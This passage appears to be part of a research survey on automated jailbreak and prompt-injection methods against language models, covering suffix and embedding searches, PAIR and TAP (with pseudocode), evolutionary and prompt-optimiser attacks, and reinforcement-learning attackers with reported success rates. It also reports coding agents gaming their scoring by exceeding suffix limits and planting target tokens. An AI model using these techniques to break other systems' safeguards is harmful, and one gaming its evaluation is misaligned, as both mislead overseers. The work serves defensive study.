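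*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) removed the template too. Its method, RAILS, makes random token swaps and keeps the best of each batch. The loss adds a large penalty as soon as the model's most likely output departs from the desired opening, so the search gets the first word right before it works on the second. RAILS stores every suffix it tries and at the end picks 100 of them, half for their low loss and half from different moments of the search. A classifier scores the full answers these suffixes produce, and RAILS then tries the best 20 on the target.

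On Llama 2 7B, with the same number of evaluations for each method, the bare random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The full version of RAILS succeeded on 80%. Limiting it to one final attempt lowered its success rate by only 2 points, so most of the gain came from checking the answers to stored suffixes instead of relying on the lowest loss. Nurlanov and colleagues conclude, much like Geisler and colleagues, that the gap between the opening phrase and a harmful answer matters more than access to gradients.

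Dropping the gradient also lets RAILS search for one suffix that works on several unrelated models. Models from different developers split text into different tokens, and gradients over different vocabularies cannot be added together. RAILS only has to pass the text to each model and add up the losses. Its suffixes worked on 83% of requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22% on GPT-4 Turbo, compared with 54%, 13% and 20% for suffixes found with GCG. All three targets were old by 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about current closed models. Suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better than those of 40 to 60, although the longer ones worked better on the model they were found on.

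### Attacks on embeddings

An attacker who runs the model can avoid the discrete jumps by feeding in embeddings directly and changing their numbers by tiny amounts, as an image attack changes pixels. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) does this at all positions at the same time, with no limit on the vectors. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2023) describes embedding attacks as considerably more powerful than attacks on tokens.

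They also search a larger set. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives 50,000 points in the space of embeddings, and almost every other point in that space corresponds to no text at all. For inputs of the same length, the worst case over text can't exceed the worst case over embeddings:

V_text ≤ V_embedding

If an attack finds a vector e on which the model misbehaves, then V_embedding ≥ s(e), but V_text could still be zero.

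Some embedding attacks exclude some real text, though. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) allows only a small shift around the embedding of each token already in the prompt. This excludes the suffixes that GCG would try, so the two attacks measure different things.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, show the gap between optimised embeddings and real tokens. To make a reasoning model think endlessly, they optimised one embedding and placed it before fifty maths problems. The model ran to its limit of 4,000 tokens every time, compared with 2% of the time normally. When they replaced the embedding with the nearest real token, the effect vanished. Adding noise or repeatedly rounding to real tokens during the optimisation did not fully close the gap. They eventually planted the vector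 in the model's own embedding table, which changes the model and so no longer tests a fixed target.

For this reason, *Reward Under Attack* (2026) repeated its embedding attacks with real tokens. The attacks tried to raise the grades that models give to the steps of a piece of reasoning. On one of these models, a Qwen model, a search over 100 tokens instead lowered the grade from 0.66 to 0.44.

Embedding attacks give a valid lower bound when the threat model allows them, as it does for an open model that anyone can download and run. They may also matter for models that accept pictures. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (2023) notes that some of these models insert an image among the text as continuous numbers, which lets an ordinary user supply input that isn't limited to tokens. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points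 out that a failed text search is no evidence of safety against an attacker who can use embeddings.

### Coding agents that design the search

By 2026, more than thirty methods related to GCG had been published, and testers mostly ran them with default settings. *Claudini* (2026) used coding agents, chiefly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to improve these methods. The agents write the search algorithms that find jailbreaks rather than writing jailbreaks directly.

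The agent starts with the code and results of 33 earlier methods. In each round, it reads the existing results, writes a new algorithm, runs it with a fixed amount of computation and checks the outcome. It then adds the algorithm to the collection and starts the next round without human involvement. Finally, the researchers run the algorithms on targets the agent has not seen. Each method gets the same suffix length and the same number of arithmetic operations, so a method cannot win by running longer.

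The first test was against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that reads messages and labels them safe or unsafe. The attack had to make it skip its reasoning and label a dangerous request safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single request, and the researchers ran them on 40 new requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best earlier method, a GCG variant called I-GCG, succeeded on 19. The best algorithms from two agent runs succeeded on 30 and 32.

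The researchers chose those two algorithms for their success on the same 40 requests, so the rates may be somewhat lower on new ones. The 80% rate is still a valid lower bound for these 40 requests. A jailbreak must also get the model behind the filter to answer, not just get past the filter.

In the second test, the agent had to make ordinary open models output ten random tokens. Because the targets were random, success depended only on the quality of the search. For comparison, the researchers tuned the settings of the 25 best earlier methods with Optuna, a standard automatic tuning program, using 100 trials for each method. Averaged over five models, the best earlier method had a loss of 3.23 with default settings and 2.51 after tuning, while the agent's best algorithm had a loss of 1.85. On Llama 2 7B, however, plain GCG with tuned settings beat all the agent's algorithms that the researchers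 tested.

Gradient-free methods did badly in this test. RAILS had an average loss of 13.0 and Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search 12.3, compared with 4.4 for untuned GCG. Random search has matched GCG on jailbreaks, but the researchers removed the parts designed for jailbreaking, such as templates and judges, and they warn that a low rank here doesn't make a method weak. The targets also differ. A chat model often produces a compliant opening anyway, so random changes may be enough to bring it out. Ten random tokens are a much harder target, and the gradient seems to help there.

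The researchers then ran the algorithms developed on random tokens against Meta-SecAlign, a model its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. Each of 50 harmless tasks came with planted text that had to make the model output one particular word. On the 70-billion-parameter version, the best earlier method, after tuning, succeeded 82% of the time, and the best agent-written algorithms succeeded 100% of the time. On the 8-billion version, an algorithm by another agent, Kimi K2.6, reached 92%, and Opus 4.6's best reached 84%. The algorithms still had to search for new suffixes for Meta-SecAlign, with full access to its weights.

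Both of these attacks aimed only to make the model produce a specific phrase, so a program could check for success. In a jailbreak, the model can produce the target phrase and then give a harmless answer, so we can't tell from these results how much the new algorithms would help there. The results do show that earlier optimisers missed a good deal of vulnerability, even after careful tuning.

The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When the researchers removed the library, leaving only GCG and internet access, the best loss on random targets rose from 0.12 to 2.12 for Opus 4.6 and from 1.06 to 6.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The agents made most of their progress by combining published methods and adjusting their settings. Their few new ideas were mainly ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing some tokens at random and resuming from the best point so far.

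The agents also cheated. In one run against the filter, after about 95 versions, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting each search from the previous best suffix. Its score improved on the development request but not on new requests. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 placed the ten target tokens in the starting suffix, which brought the loss close to zero. The researchers excluded that version from the main comparison, and on Meta-SecAlign it did worse than the best tuned earlier method.

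## Iterative search by a language model

The coding agents in *Claudini* wrote algorithms that searched for jailbreaks. A language model can also do the searching itself. It writes a prompt in ordinary prose, reads the target's reply and a score, and tries again. Its weights stay fixed while its context accumulates earlier prompts, replies and scores. Because the attacker doesn't need the target's gradients or output probabilities, the method can be used on any model accessible through a chat window.

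### Parallel conversations

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), on which several later methods build. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge scores whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the prompt, answer and score go into the attacker's conversation. The attacker then writes an assessment of how its attempts are improving, followed by a new prompt. Each prompt starts a new conversation with the target, so earlier failures can't make it more likely to refuse.

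The attacker's instructions contain worked examples and one of three approaches, which are role-play, logical argument and an appeal to authority. On Vicuna, role-play alone produced 82 of the 88 jailbreaks. In a separate test on Vicuna, removing the examples lowered the success rate from 93% to 76%, while removing the written assessment lowered it only to 87%. PAIR's success therefore depends a good deal on tactics that people had already discovered.

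By default, PAIR runs 30 conversations of up to three prompts each, for a maximum of 90 prompts per request. Chao and colleagues chose this wide, shallow search because most jailbreaks occurred at the first or second prompt. Beyond about 50 prompts in one conversation, results got worse as the attacker began to repeat itself. In practice, PAIR is closer to repeated sampling with light editing than to long refinement.

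PAIR jailbroke Vicuna on 88% of 100 requests, Gemini Pro on 73% and GPT-4 on 48%, and needed between 10 and 24 prompts per success on these models. It succeeded on 4% of requests with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. The judge was Llama Guard, an open safety classifier that missed 47% of real jailbreaks in a test against human labels and wrongly flagged 7% of the other answers. PAIR used its full budget on every request to Claude 2, about 9,000 replies in all, and Llama Guard flagged none of them, so its false-positive rate on flat refusals is evidently well below 7%.

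### A tree with pruning

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, found two weaknesses in PAIR. Its parallel conversations all start from the same instructions, so many of the first prompts follow nearly identical strategies. Most of the prompts also drift off-topic, asking for something other than the forbidden information. Their own method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), addresses both. In outline, it works like this:

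```
start a tree with one leaf: the forbidden request, no history
repeat at most d times:
    for each leaf:
        attacker reads the leaf's history and writes b new prompts
    delete every new prompt that the evaluator calls off-topic
    for each remaining prompt:
        send it to the target and get a reply
        evaluator scores the reply from 1 to 10
        if the score is 10: return the prompt
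        add the prompt, reply and score to the leaf's history
    keep only the w leaves with the highest scores
return "nothing found"
```

The branching factor b is the number of ways the attacker tries to improve each attempt. The branches build up different histories, so they tend to lead to different tactics. The width w is the maximum number of branches kept after each round. A small w concentrates the search on the most promising prompts, but may discard one that needed another round to work. The depth d is the maximum number of rounds. Mehrotra and colleagues used b = 4, w = 10 and d = 10, which allows at most 400 prompts per request.

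They tested the design by removing parts of it, with GPT-4 Turbo as the target:

| Version | Success rate | Average prompts sent to target |
|---|---|---|
| Full TAP | 84% | 22.5 |
| No off-topic pruning | 72% | 55.4 |
| No branching | 48% | 33.1 |

The version without branching got 40 fresh starts per request, so its low score isn't due to fewer attempts. Pruning off-topic prompts reduces the number of prompts used. It also raises the success rate, because an off-topic prompt can score high and take one of the ten places from a prompt that still makes the original request. An attacker whose last prompt was off-topic was also considerably more likely to write another.

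TAP had a higher success rate than PAIR on nearly every target, for example 90% against 60% on GPT-4. GPT-4 was also the judge and had a false-positive rate of 13%, but TAP still came out ahead when the researchers graded the answers by hand. On Llama 2 7B, TAP's success rate was only 4%. Mehrotra and colleagues list 54% for Greedy Coordinate Gradient on that model, although Chao and colleagues measured just 2% with other requests and another judge. A model that resists TAP's plain-English prompts may therefore still be vulnerable to a gradient attack.

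### A stored population

PAIR and TAP base each new prompt on a single line of earlier attempts, while the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues keeps a database of attempts and combines what worked in several of them. A controller picks a few past attempts, some at random and some from the best. A mutator, a language model given a description of the task, reads these attempts with their feedback and writes new versions. The system runs the new versions against the target, scores them and stores the good ones.

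The controller has to keep the population from filling up with copies of one good attack. Nasr and colleagues used MAP-Elites, which sorts attempts into a grid by properties such as length and keeps only the best attempt in each cell, so a long attack is compared only with other long attacks. But they found that the choice of evolutionary algorithm made little difference. A simpler version with one undivided database did worse in only a few settings.

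Scoring was harder because the program that checked whether each prompt injection had worked gave only a yes or no, which is too little information for the mutator to improve its attempts. The researchers therefore also gave the mutator the target's output and a score from 1 to 10 from a separate critic model. They still used the program to determine whether an attack had succeeded, and used the critic's score only to guide the search.

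This search got past most of the defences the researchers tried it on, but it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries. Results also varied a lot between runs, which suggests that several independent runs would work better than one long run, much as Chao and colleagues found for PAIR. The search tried encodings, foreign languages, fake system logs and other disguises. At a glance, the researchers saw no completely new strategy.

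### Strengths and failures of the attacker

Attacks in ordinary prose are harder to filter than gibberish suffixes. When Chao and colleagues put a perplexity filter in front of Vicuna, PAIR's success rate fell from 88% to 81%, and Greedy Coordinate Gradient's fell from 56% to 3%. The prompts came from attacks on the undefended model, so neither method had adapted to the filter. Readable attacks also help developers, who can see which excuse or framing the model accepted.

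Another advantage, at least in principle, is that a refusal often includes a reason that the attacker can use. If the stated reason is that the request could hurt someone, the attacker can recast the request as a safety lesson. It is hard to say how much this helps, since PAIR finds most of its jailbreaks before it receives much feedback.

The attacker model may refuse to write attacks. GPT-3.5 did worse as PAIR's attacker than the smaller Vicuna, succeeding 69% of the time against 78%, which Chao and colleagues attribute partly to its safety training. Newer models also refuse. *ATTCK-R* used the Qwen 3 family because most of the instruction-tuned models it tried would not attack. With Llama 3.3 70B, some runs broke down because the model replied with a plain refusal that the software could not parse. In other runs, it filled in every field correctly but never wrote a real attack. The second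 failure is worse for a tester because it produces the same log as a robust target would, a long exchange with no successful jailbreak.

Researchers often remove the attacker model's safety training so that it won't refuse to write attacks. This doesn't make the model inventive, so the search can still repeat familiar tactics and miss vulnerabilities that only other tactics would expose.

The search also depends on the judge that scores its attempts, though how much varies with the method. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) ran PAIR with two fixed attackers and changed only the judge inside the loop. Better judges were more likely to pick out the single best prompt. But when the researchers checked all 25 prompts for each request afterwards, the success rate hardly depended on the judge. PAIR's attacker apparently benefits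 little from the scores. This result doesn't necessarily extend to TAP or evolutionary search, where a bad score can remove an attempt from the search.

### Attackers and targets of different ability

In the same study, Panfilov and colleagues measured how an attacker's success depends on its ability relative to the target's. They removed the safety training of 22 open models by fine-tuning them on about 1,500 harmful examples, then tested them against 29 targets, for a total of more than 600 pairs. Each attacker used PAIR, TAP, one-shot persuasion and Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, on 50 requests from *HarmBench*. For each pair, the researchers kept the result of the best attack. A judge that played no part in the search decided whether each attack succeeded.

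They measured a model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its score. The correlation was strongest for the social-science questions, which may mean that skill at modelling people helps an attacker, though a correlation can't establish that. More capable targets were harder to break, except for four early Llama models, which were much more robust than their scores predicted.

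For each target, the researchers then fitted the curve

logit(success rate) = k · [logit(a) − logit(t)] + b

where a and t are the exam scores of attacker and target as fractions, and logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). The logit turns a fraction between 0 and 1 into a number with no upper or lower limit. The term in square brackets is the capability gap. With the median values, k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, an attacker equal to its target succeeds on about 31% of requests. The rate climbs towards 100% as the attacker pulls ahead and falls towards zero as it drops behind.

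Panfilov and colleagues modeled a human red-teamer as an attacker with a fixed score of 0.898. Their formula predicts that this attacker will succeed on 49% of requests against a target that scores 0.85, but 11% against one that scores 0.95. They conclude that human red-teaming will become less effective as models surpass human ability.

### Testing the forecast

The forecast contains no data on human attackers. It assumes that a person attacks as well as a language model with the same exam score, but nobody knows which score, if any, corresponds to a skilled red-teamer. The forecast is very sensitive to this choice. If we put the person at 0.95 instead of 0.898, the forecast for a target at 0.95 rises from 11% to 31%.

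A deeper problem is that the fitted curves vary the attacker, while the forecast varies the target. Each curve comes from many attackers on one target, so the target's safety training stays the same. But more capable targets tend to be newer, and their developers have had more time to improve safety training. Some of the apparent effect of capability may therefore be the effect of better training, which a developer could do more or less of. The early Llama models show how far training can move a target away from the trend. In the forecast's favour, the curve fitted to Qwen 2.5 models predicted results fairly well on closed reasoning models that the researchers had left out of the fit.

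The forecast also assumes that the attacker's methods don't change. In the study, TAP worked across larger capability gaps than the other attacks did, so a new method can shift the curve. People invent methods, reuse tricks across requests and share them, which the researchers acknowledge their four attacks don't cover. People can also use stronger models as tools, which makes their own exam scores matter less.

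Also, the curves only cover success within 25 attempts, whereas a determined person or a crowd may make hundreds. The worst case could therefore be high even if the forecast at 25 attempts is low. People can do worse than an automated attacker and still find jailbreaks, so company tests from 2026 in which automated attackers beat people don't rule out human success. The study gives good evidence that a weak model makes a poor attacker on a strong target, but much weaker evidence about people.

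### Results on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested these methods on recent Anthropic models. The June 2026 study covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The test set had 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, one-shot persuasion (a single rewording with no feedback) and H4RM3L, a set of fixed disguises such as encodings and role-play templates. An open Qwen model without safety training served as the attacker.

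During the attacks, a scoring model flagged apparent successes. Five judge models from five companies then evaluated each flagged answer, and Franco counted a jailbreak only if at least four of them rated it harmful. The panel rejected 84% of the successes flagged for PAIR on Opus 4.8, but only 6% of those flagged for TAP on Fable 5.1.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
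| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (part of the requests) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

The fixed disguises almost never worked, despite about 47,000 attempts on each of two models.

Franco also reports a pooled rate for TAP and persuasion, which is 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Counting a request as broken if either attack succeeded, instead of averaging the two, would give a tighter bound. Each attack made one attempt per request, so we can calculate the range of this combined rate from the counts. For Fable 5.1, it is 8.8% if the attacks' successes overlapped as much as possible and 16.4% if they never overlapped. The range is 8.5% to 11.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% to 5.4% for Fable 5.

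Even these bounds are probably loose. TAP ran with a depth of 3, a width of 4 and a branching factor of 3, which allows at most 24 prompts per request, compared with 400 in the original settings. The attacker model had only about 30 billion parameters. The panel also received only the answers that the first scorer had flagged. However, no one has checked many of the panel's verdicts by hand. In a small sample that Franco read, about a fifth of the answers opened with a refusal or a disclaimer, but most of these then supplied the forbidden content.

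On both Fable models, roughly half of TAP's successes came in the first round, before the attacker had seen any reply. This fits what Chao and colleagues found for PAIR, and means much of TAP's success came from a good first framing.

Fable 5's advantage under TAP came largely from not replying. It returned an empty answer to 44% of the prompts from TAP and persuasion, against 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP prompts that did get a reply, the success rates were 9.7% for Fable 5, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. The advantage still counts, because an empty answer gives an attacker nothing and the prompts that got replies may have been milder. Under one-shot persuasion, the success rates among answered prompts still differ widely, at 0.7% for Fable 5, 3.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

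Success rates differed greatly between topics, so a model with a low overall rate can still have a serious weakness in one area. Across TAP and persuasion attacks combined, 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation succeeded against Fable 5.1, and 26.7% of attempts about phishing and ransomware succeeded against Opus 4.8. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, where 21.7% of attempts succeeded.

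Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, yielded to attacks more often than its predecessor. Franco used a newer attacker on it, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but a stronger attacker can't easily explain why Fable 5.1 was also safer than Fable 5 on child-safety requests under TAP. Robustness evidently doesn't necessarily rise with each release, contrary to what a forecast based on capability alone would predict.

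### Prompt optimisers as attackers

Developers already have tools that automatically rewrite prompts to improve a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Such a tool tries a prompt on a set of examples, measures the results, and has a language model propose a better prompt. Changing the measure from task performance to attack success is enough to turn the tool into an attacker.

*When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (Shamsi, Chekuru and colleagues, 2026) used three prompt optimisers from DSPy, a widely used software library. The optimisers started from a one-line system prompt that told the model always to answer, and searched for a replacement that would draw the most dangerous answers to 150 harmful questions. GPT-5.1 scored each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (actively dangerous). The most successful optimiser, SIMBA, needed at most four rounds.

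| Target | Average danger score before | After SIMBA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.09 | 0.79 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.77 |

A score of 0.79 is an average degree of danger, not the share of attacks that succeeded. The same judge guided the search and measured the result, so the optimisers may have learned to exploit its mistakes. The researchers checked 25 answers by hand and agreed with the scores, but 25 is too few to rule this out, especially for the smaller gains.

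The optimisers also rewrote the system prompt, which users of an ordinary chat website usually can't do, so their results don't give a lower bound on such a website's vulnerability. This hardly matters for Qwen 3 8B, since anyone can download the model and change its system prompt. The result is still a warning to developers, because the attack required no new search method and no expertise in jailbreaking.

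Optimisers of this kind, like PAIR, TAP and evolutionary search, improve the text but don't change the model that writes it. *Red-TTT* (2026) identifies this as a limit, because an attacker with frozen weights draws on much the same range of ideas however many attempts it makes. Its method updates the attacker's weights during the attack on each request. With 120 samples per request, this raised the average success rate from 55.9% to 72.4%.

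## Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

Red-TTT retrains its attacker on every request. More often, researchers train an attacker on many requests and then keep its weights fixed while it attacks new ones. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced this approach. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model. The attacker was also a copy of Gopher, and a classifier decided which replies were offensive. Before training, 3.7% of the attacker's half a million questions drew an offensive reply. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% of its questions did. But 78% of the trained attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible worked so well. Later trained attackers have similarly succeeded often but with little variety in their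 attacks.

### From rewards to new weights

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy is the attacker model itself, which gives a probability π(p | g) to every prompt p it could write for a goal g. The reward r(p) is a number that rates the outcome. In the simplest case it is 1 if the target misbehaves and 0 if it doesn't. Training looks for the attacker weights θ that give the highest average reward:

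J(θ) = E[r(p)], where p is sampled from π given g

The policy gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises J fastest:

∇J(θ) = E[r(p) · ∇ log π(p | g)]

The attacker writes some prompts, the target answers them, and training makes the prompts with high rewards more likely. Geisler and colleagues used the same identity to improve a suffix, but they needed the target's weights because the random text in their formula came from the target. Here the random text comes from the attacker, so the computation doesn't need the target's weights, and the target can be a closed model that returns only text.

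Raw rewards are a poor guide because some goals are much easier than others. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind most recent trained attackers, therefore compares attempts at the same goal. The attacker writes a group of prompts for one goal, and each prompt gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the attacker writes four prompts and only the first works, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The first prompt gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each. Training makes the first prompt more likely and the others less likely. If three of the four prompts had worked, each success would have received +0.58, so a lone success on a hard goal gets three times the advantage of each of three successes on an easier goal.

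GRPO also limits how far a single batch can shift the attacker's probabilities. The standard version adds a KL penalty that grows as the attacker drifts from its starting model.

### When every attempt fails

If all four prompts fail, every reward equals the mean, all the advantages are zero, and the attacker learns nothing. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, work out how often this happens. If each prompt succeeds with probability s, a group of K prompts contains both a success and a failure with probability

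1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

With groups of eight, about a third of the groups are useful when s = 5%, but fewer than one in a hundred are when s = 0.1%. An attacker training against a well-defended target can therefore get too few useful groups to begin learning.

Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, which introduced an attacker called RL-Hammer. They used InjecAgent, a test in which planted text must make an agent take a particular harmful action. An attacker trained with plain GRPO reached a success rate of about 60% on the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, but its rate stayed near zero on commercial models and models with defences. Training first on an easy model and then on a hard one also failed, because the attacker had specialised in tricks that worked only on the easy model.

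Partway through training on an easy model, the RL-Hammer attacker occasionally wrote a prompt that also worked on a hard one, so the researchers trained it on both models at once. A prompt that broke both earned the full reward, and a prompt that broke only one earned part of it. They also dropped the KL penalty, because the attacker didn't need to remain a good general assistant. On 100 test cases, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 72% against GPT-5, compared with 0% against both before training.

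*PISmith*, by Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), addresses the case where successes are rare but not absent. Plain GRPO reinforces the few prompts that happened to work, so the attacker's output becomes repetitive and it stops exploring before it has found anything generally effective. PISmith rewards varied output when variety drops too low, and gives extra weight to successes while they are scarce. The researchers trained the attacker on 100 examples and tested it on 13 sets of tasks against the 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign. On average, a single attempt succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 48% for RL-Hammer and 5% for plain GRPO. Without the variety bonus, the rate fell to 9%. TAP and PAIR, adapted to prompt injection, reached 11% and 16%.

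Such comparisons tend to favour the team that runs them. *AutoDojo* (2026) retrained RL-Hammer and PISmith on their published schedules, with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini as the target. Both did better against nearly every defence than after a shorter training run, but AutoDojo's own attack still did best against eight defences.

PISmith's remedies work only if the attacker succeeds at least occasionally. When Yin, Jin and colleagues used PISmith against two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded. They solved this by training one attacker on a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each new stage, they froze the attacker and checked that it could already break the next target at least some of the time. The table gives success rates on AgentDyn, a set of 560 prompt injection cases.

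| Training targets, in order | Tested on | One attempt | Within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Luna | Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna | Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Luna | 69.6% | 93.8% |
| Terra | Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, Terra | Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, Luna, Terra | Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

RL-Hammer also scored 0% on both models. However, the same small attacker, trained with the same algorithm, broke Luna in 93.8% of cases after practising on the right intermediate targets. A tester who had run only the two best published methods could reasonably have reported that Luna was robust. When training started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker almost always failed. OpenAI has reported success against frontier models with GPT-Red, an internal attacker trained by self-play, but has not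 released the model or the details of its training.

Another remedy is to grade the attempts more finely. Chen, Zhang and Tramer, in *Learning to Inject*, note that random suffixes almost never make an agent call a specific tool with the right parameters, so a yes-or-no reward gives the training no direction. They use a learned reward that scores candidates by comparison and can rank one failure above another. Graded rewards carry a risk under GRPO, which divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Rewards of 0.02, 0.01, 0.01 and 0 therefore give advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. If all four attempts failed, small quirks of the judge can steer the training as strongly as a real success would.

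A warm start, which begins reinforcement learning with a partly trained attacker, avoids some of the early failures. Perez and colleagues first trained their attacker to imitate questions that had already drawn offensive replies. *Climbing the Hill* repeats the warm start across a series of targets, beginning each stage with the weights from the one before.

### Slingshot's short commands

In *David vs. Goliath*, Nellessen and Kachman (2026) trained an attacker called Slingshot to manipulate another AI agent, the Operator, by talking to it. The Operator has access to email, bank accounts and other tools in AgentDojo. Slingshot has no tools of its own and has to get the Operator to do something it would normally refuse, such as handing over a customer's passport number. A program checks whether the Operator did it.

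Slingshot started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, and the Operator was a 32-billion-parameter model of the same family. The researchers used CISPO, a close relative of GRPO. Half the training conversations were with an Operator whose system prompt told it to watch for security problems, and half were with an Operator that had no such warning. The reward combined several of the remedies above:

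R = (success + coherence) × penalties

Success is 0 or 1, and a judge model scores the coherence of the attack from 0 to 1. The penalties halve the reward if the Operator refuses, multiply it by 0.4 if the Operator ends the conversation, and reduce it for gibberish. Training took 156 GPU-hours. Removing the coherence score lowered the final success rate from 67.0% to 58.5%, so this graded part of the reward was not essential.

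The test used 41 new tasks with 100 attempts at each. Slingshot succeeded on 67.0% of attempts, while the untrained model, even with instructions on how to attack, succeeded on 1.7%. The expected number of attempts before the first success fell from 52.3 to 1.3. This last comparison makes Slingshot look somewhat better than it is, because each average covers only the tasks that the attacker solved at least once. The baseline is also low partly because the researchers chose test tasks on which the untrained model had succeeded in at most 6% of attempts.

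Slingshot learned to write brief orders, about 70 tokens long, in the style of a system instruction. The orders required exact execution and contained no persuasion, whereas Nellessen and Kachman had expected elaborate social engineering. A version limited to one message did almost as well during training as one allowed three, with peak success rates of 73.1% and 77.4%.

The researchers conclude that breaking such agents doesn't require complex persuasion. That holds for this Operator, a mid-sized open model that was already old in 2026, but it is weak evidence about targets on which blunt orders fail. Once a short command earns the full reward, the attacker can't earn more by testing whether a long conversation would also work, and three messages leave little room for one.

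### Attackers that react to each reply

Longer conversations make it harder to tell which messages helped the attack succeed. If the fifth message gets the forbidden answer, the first four may have contributed or been useless, but standard GRPO gives the whole attempt a single score.

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), a team at Microsoft, addressed this in June 2026 in *Learning to Attack and Defend*. Their attacker, trained with a method called AdvGRPO, reads each of the target's replies before writing its next message. A judge scores every reply as

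a · (c + d) / 200

where a is how closely the reply matches the forbidden request, c is how harmful it is and d is how detailed it is, each from 0 to 10. An off-topic reply therefore scores zero however long it is. A second score rates the attacker's own messages, so that it doesn't drift to an easier request or start answering the request itself. The attacker first learned to write single messages and then moved on to conversations. The target throughout was GPT-4.1.

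The researchers also tested, as attackers, models whose refusals had been removed by other methods. For one of these, they also reported results for the original model, so readers can separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of training to attack. The figures are success rates against GPT-4.1 on HarmBench requests.

| Attacker (Qwen 2.5 14B) | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
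| Original model | 33.0% | 60.0% |
| Stripped of refusals | 25.5% | 55.0% |
| Trained with AdvGRPO | 79.5% | 91.0% |

The stripped model was no better than the original and possibly a little worse. A version of GPT-4o fine-tuned to drop its safety behaviour did worse still, with a success rate of 11.5% in conversation. That rose to 35.5% when it followed Crescendo, a multi-turn strategy designed by people. A model that is willing to attack doesn't necessarily know how, so a tester who uses an "uncensored" model as the attacker and finds few jailbreaks has learned little about how vulnerable the target is.

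An attacker model's own refusals can still be its main obstacle. Qwen 3.5 9B, which reasons before it answers, began with a success rate of 0.5% because it kept recognising the task and refusing it. An extra reward for reasoning that stayed committed to the task fixed this within about ten training steps, and the trained model reached a 71.0% success rate with a single message.

It is less clear how much the attacker gains from reading the replies. SEMA, an earlier GRPO attacker, writes all its messages in advance. When both attackers were built on the same Qwen model, AdvGRPO succeeded on 91.0% of the HarmBench requests and SEMA on 84.5%, but SEMA did slightly better on the AdvBench requests, with 92.5% against 90.0%. The two also differ in their rewards and training, so even the HarmBench gap may have other causes.

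Scoring each reply separately gives almost no reward to a harmless opening message that makes a later request easier. *MJ* (July 2026) gives each message credit for later progress as well as for its immediate effect. *SEMA-Auto* (October 2026) also lets the attacker read the replies and has it decide at each turn whether to continue. Untrained models do this badly, giving up after a refusal or continuing after the target has complied but added a disclaimer.

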